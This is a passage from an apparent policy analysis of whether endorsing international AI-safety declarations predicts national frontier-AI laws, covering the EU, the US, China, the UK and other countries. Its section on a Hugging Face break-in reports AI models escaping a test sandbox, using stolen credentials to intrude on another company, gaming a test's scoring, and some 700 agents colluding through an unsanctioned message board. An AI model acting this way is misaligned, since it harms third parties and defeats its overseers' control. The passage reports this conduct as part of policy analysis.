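The framework scores what governments have written and does not measure enforcement. This is a serious limit in a case like South Korea's. Article 32 names the duties, the companies and the responsible minister, so it would probably score fairly well, even though the government thought it did not apply to any model and had postponed most fines.

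The framework also cannot show whether endorsers do more than other countries, because all eight jurisdictions that Prabhakar and colleagues compare endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Adding non-endorsers would allow that comparison, but it could be partly circular. One of the 25 criteria is international harmonisation, and an evaluator may count participation in international agreements as evidence for it, so endorsing a declaration could itself raise a government's score. The effect would be small, since the criterion carries 4% of the total weight, and researchers could easily avoid it by leaving the criterion out.

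### Bills that have not become law

Brazil's Senate was already considering a general AI bill in May 2023, six months before Bletchley, and passed it in December 2024. The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed a vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

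By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero described its progress in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). It would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, so whether it passes probably depends on arguments that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

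Canada came closer than most endorsers to a rule specifically for frontier AI. The government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it proposed amendments that included duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. In June 2025, the next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wanted to put less emphasis on regulation.

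Canada's bill failed because of a change of leader, and Brazil's stalled in a legislature with other priorities. Neither case shows that a government stopped believing in the risks it had acknowledged at Bletchley. But such failures make it hard to predict laws from endorsements, because ministers who endorse a declaration still need a legislature to pass a bill. A forecaster who knew in November 2023 that Canada had endorsed the declaration and introduced a bill would have had good reason to expect a law by now, but none has passed.

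### Countries that were not at Bletchley

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March. Neither country attended the Bletchley summit or has endorsed the declaration since. Both laws sort AI systems by risk and put duties on the riskier ones, but neither appears to single out the developers of the most capable models. Kazakhstan also created a ministry for AI in 2025, which suggests its law was at least partly industrial policy.

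Norway was not at Bletchley either. It is outside the EU but adopts most EU single-market law. In 2025 its government consulted on a bill to apply the AI Act. Once that process is complete, Norway will have a frontier-specific rule without having endorsed the declaration.

These three countries are a biased sample that makes non-endorsers look very active, because they are of interest mainly for having legislated. The table below gives a fairer comparison by including every member of the United Nations, with the EU's members counted as one jurisdiction. That leaves 24 endorsers and 143 others. Under the narrow definition, a jurisdiction has acted if it has a rule in force specifically for frontier AI. Under the broad definition, any law in force that covers AI in general is enough, even if its main purpose is to promote the industry.

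| | Narrow: acted | Narrow: did not act | Broad: acted | Broad: did not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 2 | 22 | 3 | 21 |
| Did not endorse | 0 | 143 | At least 4 | At most 139 |

Under the narrow definition, both jurisdictions that acted, the EU and South Korea, had endorsed the declaration. The broad definition adds one endorser (Japan) and four non-endorsers (Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Peru and El Salvador), so most of the jurisdictions that acted had not endorsed it. Peru passed its law in July 2023, before the declaration existed.

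Endorsers still act at a higher rate than other countries under both definitions, 8% against 0% and 13% against about 3%. But the 143 others include dozens of very small or very poor states that would be unlikely to pass an AI law in any circumstances. Broadening the definition further to include voluntary guidance and national strategies would not help, because all 24 endorsers would then count as having acted and the measure could not distinguish between them.

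The comparison depends more on how one counts the EU than on which definition one chooses. The AI Act binds all 27 member states, but only six appear individually on the summit's list.

| How to count EU members | Narrow: endorsers | Narrow: others | Broad: endorsers | Broad: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one endorser | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 143 (0%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 4 of 143 (3%) |
| Six endorsed and 21 did not | 7 of 29 (24%) | 21 of 164 (13%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 25 of 164 (15%) |
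| All 27 endorsed through the EU | 28 of 50 (56%) | 0 of 143 (0%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 4 of 143 (3%) |

The last row could support the claim that endorsement predicts frontier regulation, at 56% against 0%. The middle row could support a sceptic's case, because three-quarters of the countries with a frontier-specific rule (21 of 28) are not on the list of endorsers. Both rows count the same two laws. The first row is the most defensible, because the EU made one decision to regulate, not 27.

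The selective guest list also makes the comparison difficult. Natorski observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. Nearly every country with a leading AI industry endorsed the declaration, so there are hardly any comparable countries that did not.

Comparing only G20 members offers a partial solution because they are all large economies. Outside the EU, twelve member countries endorsed the declaration and four (Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) did not. By the end of 2025, two of the twelve, Japan and South Korea, had passed a general AI law, and none of the four had. But if each of the four had the same one-in-six chance of passing such a law as the endorsers, there would be a 48% chance that none of them would. The result is therefore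 consistent with endorsement having either no effect or a large one.

### Other predictors

EU membership predicts frontier-specific rules far better than endorsement does. All 27 EU members have such rules, compared with one of the other 166 members of the United Nations. Being on the Bletchley list makes no difference within the EU, because the same law binds all 27 members, only six of which were on the list. Outside the EU, South Korea is the only one of 23 endorsers with a frontier-specific rule, and none of the 143 other countries has one. Any predictive value endorsement has outside the EU therefore depends on a single country.

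The EU had been working on the Act for two and a half years when it endorsed the declaration. It is reasonable to focus on the EU's own endorsement, since the EU made the law, but that endorsement is an example of screening, as with the safety institutes.

A general AI bill already in progress is another useful sign. Four endorsers had well-advanced bills before November 2023. Both frontier-specific rules grew out of these bills, while Brazil is still debating its bill and Canada has abandoned its own. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate. Still, no endorser without such a bill has since acquired a national frontier-specific rule that is still in force, so a forecaster in 2023 would have done better to look at pending bills than at who was going to Bletchley.

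National governments seem less likely to regulate frontier developers when they have their own, even though they have more to regulate. The United States and China have the strongest developers, and neither has a national frontier-specific rule in force of the kind the EU has. The EU's rule falls mainly on foreign companies, which makes it less politically risky because those companies employ few EU voters. The French and German governments became less keen on the rule when they had developers of their own to protect.

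Having the industry nearby does not rule out regulation. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026. However, the law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which is less burdensome than a duty that could delay a release.

South Korea may eventually provide a better test. It has a frontier-specific rule but is still trying to catch up with the leading developers, and its government is funding a national project to build advanced models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI council, wanted to review whether the project could still narrow the gap. Ha also warned that the United States could again restrict exports of its best models, as it had in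 June. If the project succeeds, the government will have to decide whether to enforce Article 32 against companies it has funded to reach the frontier.

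## The United States and China: stated positions and domestic policy over time

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and neither has a national rule specific to frontier AI today. The United States had one when it endorsed the declaration but cancelled it less than 15 months later. In 2026, under the president who had cancelled the rule, the government blocked two frontier models. China has never had such a rule, although it has regulated generative AI since before the summit, under the same leadership.

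### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the order instructed federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as applying mainly to government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

One part of the order did bind companies, by requiring them to report large training runs and safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It was a frontier-specific rule but a light one, since a company could report alarming results and still release its model.

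The American delegation therefore went to Bletchley with its policy already written. The declaration called for more transparency from private developers, and the executive order had just required some. This is what von Stein calls screening. A forecaster who had read the order would have learned little more about the Biden administration from its endorsement of the declaration two days later.

The rule was easy to cancel because it depended on an executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring the reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time either, so the lack of a federal statute did not begin with Donald Trump.

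Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, that he would cancel Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to repeal it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan centred on American leadership in AI and the removal of barriers to developing it. His campaign promise was specific, dated and addressed to his own voters. It predicted federal policy much better than the US endorsement at Bletchley did, although nobody knew in November 2023 who would win the election.

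The refusal to endorse the Paris text came three weeks after the revocation and matched the administration's domestic policy. But the administration still addressed dangerous models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in the plan, most of which concern innovation, infrastructure, adoption and foreign policy. The plan also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, and for research into controlling AI systems.

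The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan give a better idea of his priorities. They dealt with ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. None put a safety duty on frontier developers.

### Three states that endorsed nothing

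American states do not attend the summits, so California, New York and Illinois have not endorsed the declarations. They have nevertheless enacted the only general rules specific to frontier AI that now exist in the United States.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the framework must cover cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an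 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also defines "catastrophic," which governments left undefined at Bletchley. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest because it will require large developers to pay for an independent annual audit from 2028. No other state requires this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

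Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an order generally cannot override the frontier laws without an act of Congress.

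The campaign continued in 2026. The White House published a legislative proposal that would override state laws and create no new regulator. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the proposal as not enacted. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily suspend some state laws, and that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. That case concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination, so a federal victory would not directly affect the three frontier laws.

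All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, which suggests that party explains much of the difference between them and Washington. It doesn't explain all of it, because nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep their AI laws, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's first bill.

### The federal government intervenes in 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026. He rejected the draft a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.

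The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of such models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. BGR puts the voluntary review at 30 days.

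Trump's order rules out anything stronger. It begins by refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It also disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless considers it a change of direction, calling it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release, although the government's own institute already had testing agreements with several developers.

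Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step the order had said it would not require. Anthropic suspended both models. On 26 or 27 June, the government let the company supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining limits on 30 June after a review of national security concerns.

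Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions, so OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the whole two-month episode as having "few rules or transparency".

The motive is disputed. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, stressed that the Commerce Department had never explained its controls and that they followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government may therefore have been punishing a company it was quarrelling with. That would not fully explain the restrictions on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was not part of the quarrel. Fear that the models could be used in cyberattacks fits both cases better, but the government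 has not published its reasons, so nobody outside it can be sure.

These restrictions were binding, and they fell on the most capable models, probably because of the risks those models posed. They don't amount to a frontier-specific rule, because they set no general duty that developers could look up and follow. The government made separate decisions about particular models, using powers written for exports, and reversed the first decision within weeks. But the restrictions are stronger evidence of belief in the risks than Biden's reporting duty, because the government accepted costs to American companies to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, under a president who had refused to endorse the Paris text.

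### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had broken out of an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

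According to Nolan's article, the aim of the attack was to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that the models were taking. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's assessment, their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than obtaining the answers.

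The incident exposed a gap in the federal restrictions. Officials had focused on who could use a model after its release, but the break-in happened during a company's own testing, and one of the two models was never meant for the public. The Seoul ministers' sentence about national frameworks had the same gap, although the ministers had described this behaviour, a model evading human oversight, as a severe risk.

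In a statement published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan explains that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies wanted government-backed checks that would hold everyone to the same rules.

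In mid-September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow their work on the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said only China was pleased about it, according to an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks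 presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers, as happened at Hugging Face. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord closely resembles in form the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House collected in 2023, but the new promises are easier to check. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has an auditor, but the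 accord has no penalty for a company that doesn't, and an auditor's value depends on how much the company lets it examine.

On 16 November, before the accord, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

### President, industry and incidents

The change of president almost completely explains the revocation of Biden's order. Trump had promised to revoke it and did so on his first day, and no incident or new evidence about AI came in between. This is a very clear example of Patell and Guest's "type shift". A change of president cannot explain what happened in 2026, because the same president who had removed a reporting duty then allowed his officials to hold back whole models.

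Industry influence explains the form of federal policy better than its timing. Sacks's reported objection came just before the May draft shrank, and the accord left companies to police themselves. But the companies did not all want the same thing. By July many senior people in the industry were asking the government to do more. The June restrictions also cost Anthropic and OpenAI money, and an administration that simply did what the industry wanted would not have imposed them.

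The Hugging Face attack cannot explain all of the 2026 shift in US policy, because it took place in July. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 in early June, and the Commerce Department had acted in the middle of that month. The models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had changed before either step. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

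The attack better explains the accord, which Basu presents as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Incidents apparently persuaded the administration that it had to respond, and it chose a voluntary approach because of its dislike of regulation and the companies' preferences. A different president might have responded to the same incident by proposing a bill.

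The Bletchley Declaration isn't needed to explain any of these changes. Biden acted before it, Trump reversed him despite it, and the 2026 restrictions followed from capabilities that would have worried security officials in any country, whatever its government had endorsed.

### China's binding rules

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit. A company must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, deals fairly in commercial settings, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

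China's procedure for assessing AI services is stricter than any general rule the US federal government has adopted, because regulators can stop a service before the public uses it. A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk for these assessments, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. A model could therefore pass even if it were dangerously good at helping someone design a pathogen.

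Two later measures extended the system without changing its emphasis. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated material that might mislead people and embed a hidden marker in the file. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, added an article that covers monitoring and assessing AI risks. This was the first time a national statute had addressed AI safety, but the article describes what the state will support and strengthen, and leaves any specific duties for developers to other rules.

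These measures apply to many kinds of services offered to the public, crude or advanced, rather than specifically to frontier AI. Regulators adopted them mainly to control content and protect users. China also has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan for 2023, so a forecaster that November could reasonably have expected one, but the draft, like Canada's bill, did not become law.

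### Catastrophic risk in Chinese guidance

Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. An update a year later made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The third version came out on 14 September 2026.

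The first version appeared only four months after China declined to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers described much the same risks. China's decision not to endorse the statement therefore did not mean that its government rejected the idea of severe AI risk. China did endorse the Paris and New Delhi texts, which did not claim that AI poses severe risks, so its endorsements tell us almost nothing about which risks its officials were writing about at home.

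Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese authorities now treat AI as a possible source of catastrophe. Their best evidence is a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

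This shows that senior leaders have paid attention to the subject, but it is less clear what kind of emergency they had in mind. The same list includes network data security, and the government's emergency guidelines for generative AI cover tampering with models and AI-generated cyberattacks among ten categories of incident. A leak or a political scandal might also count as an AI security incident. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures mainly address content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which implies that the current rules do not already do this.

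Companies and research institutes have voluntarily filled some of the gap. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests changed anything.

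### What the foreign ministry said in September 2026

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view, noting Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that AI should develop openly and for everyone's benefit, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

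Guo was probably objecting at least partly to the questioner's description of China's progress as a threat to the United States. The English transcript alone suggests that China dismissed warnings about AI as scaremongering, but the Chinese wording makes this less likely. The state news agency Xinhua quotes him in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) as objecting to people who spread "threat narratives" of various kinds. The phrase is broad enough to cover warnings about the technology as well, and Guo may have been content to leave it ambiguous.

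The next day Bloomberg asked Guo to clarify, and specifically to say how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to produce biological weapons. This time he spoke about risk directly, saying that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to strengthen safeguards that stop it "from getting out of control", and that China takes AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He cited the new version of the safety framework, released the day before (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*).

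He did not answer the question about biological weapons, beyond a general reference to preventing "abuse and misuse", and he took no position on whether companies should slow down. The full Chinese text that Sina republished ends with the argument that a few countries or companies cannot produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xi had already raised this theme in a July speech in Shanghai on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*.

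The second answer acknowledges both misuse and loss of control, so it is consistent with what China endorsed at Bletchley. But a spokesperson's reply to a journalist doesn't commit the government to anything, which makes it weak evidence of what the government will do. The framework he cited is somewhat better evidence because officials had to decide which risks to include and what to recommend, but companies remain free to ignore it.

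### Would the endorsements have improved a forecast?

Each government has endorsed a text at three of the four summits. A count of endorsements would give them the same score, although their policies at the time of each summit had little in common.

| Summit | United States: position | United States: domestic policy | China: position | China: domestic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Frontier reporting duty, two days old | Endorsed | Assessments of public generative AI services since August |
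| Seoul, May 2024 | Endorsed all three texts | Reporting duty in force, no statute | Endorsed none | Safety framework four months away |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Reporting duty revoked in January | Endorsed | AI incidents added to the national emergency plan |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | No federal frontier rule; models blocked four months later | Endorsed | Cybersecurity Law amendments in force since January |

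The United States' summit positions matched a change in its domestic policy only once, when it refused to sign the Paris declaration. But that refusal would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that the administration would leave frontier models alone. The US endorsement in New Delhi also gave no indication of the restrictions on these models, because the text did not mention frontier risk and almost every government present accepted it.

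Suppose a forecaster in November 2023 had to estimate the probability that each country would have a national frontier-specific rule in force three years later. She might start at 40% for the United States, because of Biden's order, and 30% for China, because of its draft law. She could then ignore the endorsements, treat them as weak evidence with the likelihood ratio of 1.09 from the earlier pooling example, or take them roughly at face value with a ratio of 3. All these numbers are invented, but in fact neither country had such a rule in force three years later.

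Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Ignores the endorsement | Treats it as weak evidence | Takes it at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: forecast | 40% | 42% | 67% |
| United States: Brier score | 0.160 | 0.177 | 0.444 |
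| China: forecast | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| China: Brier score | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.316 |

The endorsements would have made both forecasts slightly worse if she had treated them as weak evidence, and much worse if she had trusted them. Two cases can't prove that endorsements are bad evidence in general, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. For example, the 2024 American election was close and could have gone the other way, in which case Biden's reporting duty might have survived.

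China kept the same leadership and still did not adopt frontier rules, which suggests that elections are not the only reason endorsements fail to predict such rules. The best predictor of China's policy in 2026 was its policy in August 2023, before Bletchley. The government continued to regulate mainly content and social stability, as it had before the summit, and added catastrophic risk to its guidance.

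The endorsements would have been more useful for a different question. If the forecaster had been asked whether the American government would interfere with the release of a frontier model on security grounds by the end of 2026, an endorsement would have shifted her forecast slightly in the right direction. Biden's order would have shifted it further, because the government had already used it to assert a legal power over frontier developers.

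The text of the Bletchley Declaration was a more useful guide to later policy than its list of signatories. The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and when the United States eventually held back frontier models, it appears to have done so because the models could carry out cyberattacks. A forecaster could have used the declaration to guess which danger would first make a government act, though most security experts in 2023 would probably have guessed the same.

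## The United Kingdom and Australia: legislation promised, postponed and reconsidered

At Bletchley, Britain and Australia both accepted the claim about catastrophic harm, and in 2024 both governments proposed binding rules for the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 Britain had postponed its bill and Australia had abandoned its plan. Both returned to the subject in autumn 2026, but neither has a rule in force specifically for these models.

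### A promise made in opposition

The Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit did not want a new law on AI. In a March 2023 white paper, it asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, each in its own field. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This left nobody responsible for a general-purpose model that both medical devices and banks might depend on. Ministers kept the policy after endorsing the declaration, and in May 2024 the Commons science committee agreed with the policy, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

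Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation" of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The new government repeated the promise of regulation in its legislative programme that month but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year.

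Parliament made creating such deepfakes an offence in 2025, which kept the part of the government's promise that restricted people who misuse AI. But by September 2026 the government had still not introduced the promised bill to restrict the companies developing the most powerful models, as Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*.

The Conservative government endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but never promised to impose binding rules on frontier developers. That promise came from Labour, which was in opposition at the time and had no part in the endorsement, so anyone who predicted the promise from the endorsement would have been right only by chance.

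In theory, Labour's promise was a costlier signal than the endorsement, because the party made it to voters and specified whom the rules would bind. Yet breaking it seems to have done the government little political harm. An audience cost depends on voters caring about the subject, and probably few people in 2024 chose a party for its policy on frontier AI.

### Why Britain postponed the bill

In January 2025 the UK government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The plan aimed to increase public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030 and to create "growth zones" where data centres could get power and planning permission more easily. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) presented the plan as a way to accelerate growth and enclosed the latest international scientific report on AI safety, evidently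 seeing no conflict between the two.

The next month, Britain refused to endorse the Paris text and put off the frontier bill indefinitely. Many commentators concluded that Keir Starmer's government was trying to please President Trump and avoid tariffs. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also linked the mood in Paris to "post-election political realities".

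Critch and Luke doubt this explanation in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an analysis for Queen Mary University of London. They argue that British governments have alternated since 2017 between limiting AI's risks and maximising growth, and that Starmer's government chose growth from the start. The action plan called light regulation a "source of strength" and advised Britain to keep its advantage over more regulated countries. The government also told regulators to do more for growth and forced out the chair of the competition authority. Critch and Luke think ministers feared that AI companies would invest less in Britain if it regulated their models more strictly.

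The dates support what they say about the plan. Kyle commissioned it in the government's first months, before the American election, and the government published it a week before Trump took office.

The domestic explanation fits the bill's delay less well. The bill would have bound only a handful of companies, so nearly every British business could have been lightly regulated even if it had passed. Kyle was also still promising the bill months after commissioning the plan. Britain's growth problem was much the same in February 2025 as it had been in November 2024, but the American administration had changed. The domestic explanation therefore accounts better for the general direction of policy, while American pressure, or the expectation of it, accounts better for the timing of the delay. The government's complaint that the Paris text was too weak on national security explains neither, since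 that concern was a reason to bring the bill forward.

The explanations also overlap, because most of the companies that ministers wanted to invest in Britain were American. By December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was combining them, arguing that because Britain depends on America's leading models, it should not adopt policies that might restrict its access to them. He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

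Some evidence supports his concern about access. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must have caused the delays there. The EU's frontier rules might explain at most the four-point gap between the EU and Britain, and its other digital laws could explain part of that. Having more releases delayed or withheld is a real drawback, but a fairly small one compared with a risk the government has called catastrophic.

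### Parliament's list of gaps

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, faced pressure from two parliamentary committees in autumn 2026. On 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and called for immediate action. The committee wanted a general AI law and a single regulator, mainly to protect people from discrimination, intrusive surveillance and decisions they could not challenge. A law that dealt only with these harms would not be a frontier-specific rule.

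Ministers gave different impressions of their plans. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, according to Hansard, Lord Wood of Anfield said in a written answer to the Lords that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This was essentially the Conservative policy of 2023. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

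The Commons business committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence to representatives of both companies, as well as Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

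Besides the missing risk thresholds and the lack of a legal right to examine models, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified eight gaps:

- Nobody independent has to verify what companies claim about safety.
- Controls are too weak on how companies train models and use them internally before release.
- A developer does not have to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.
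- Developers have no general duty to report incidents.
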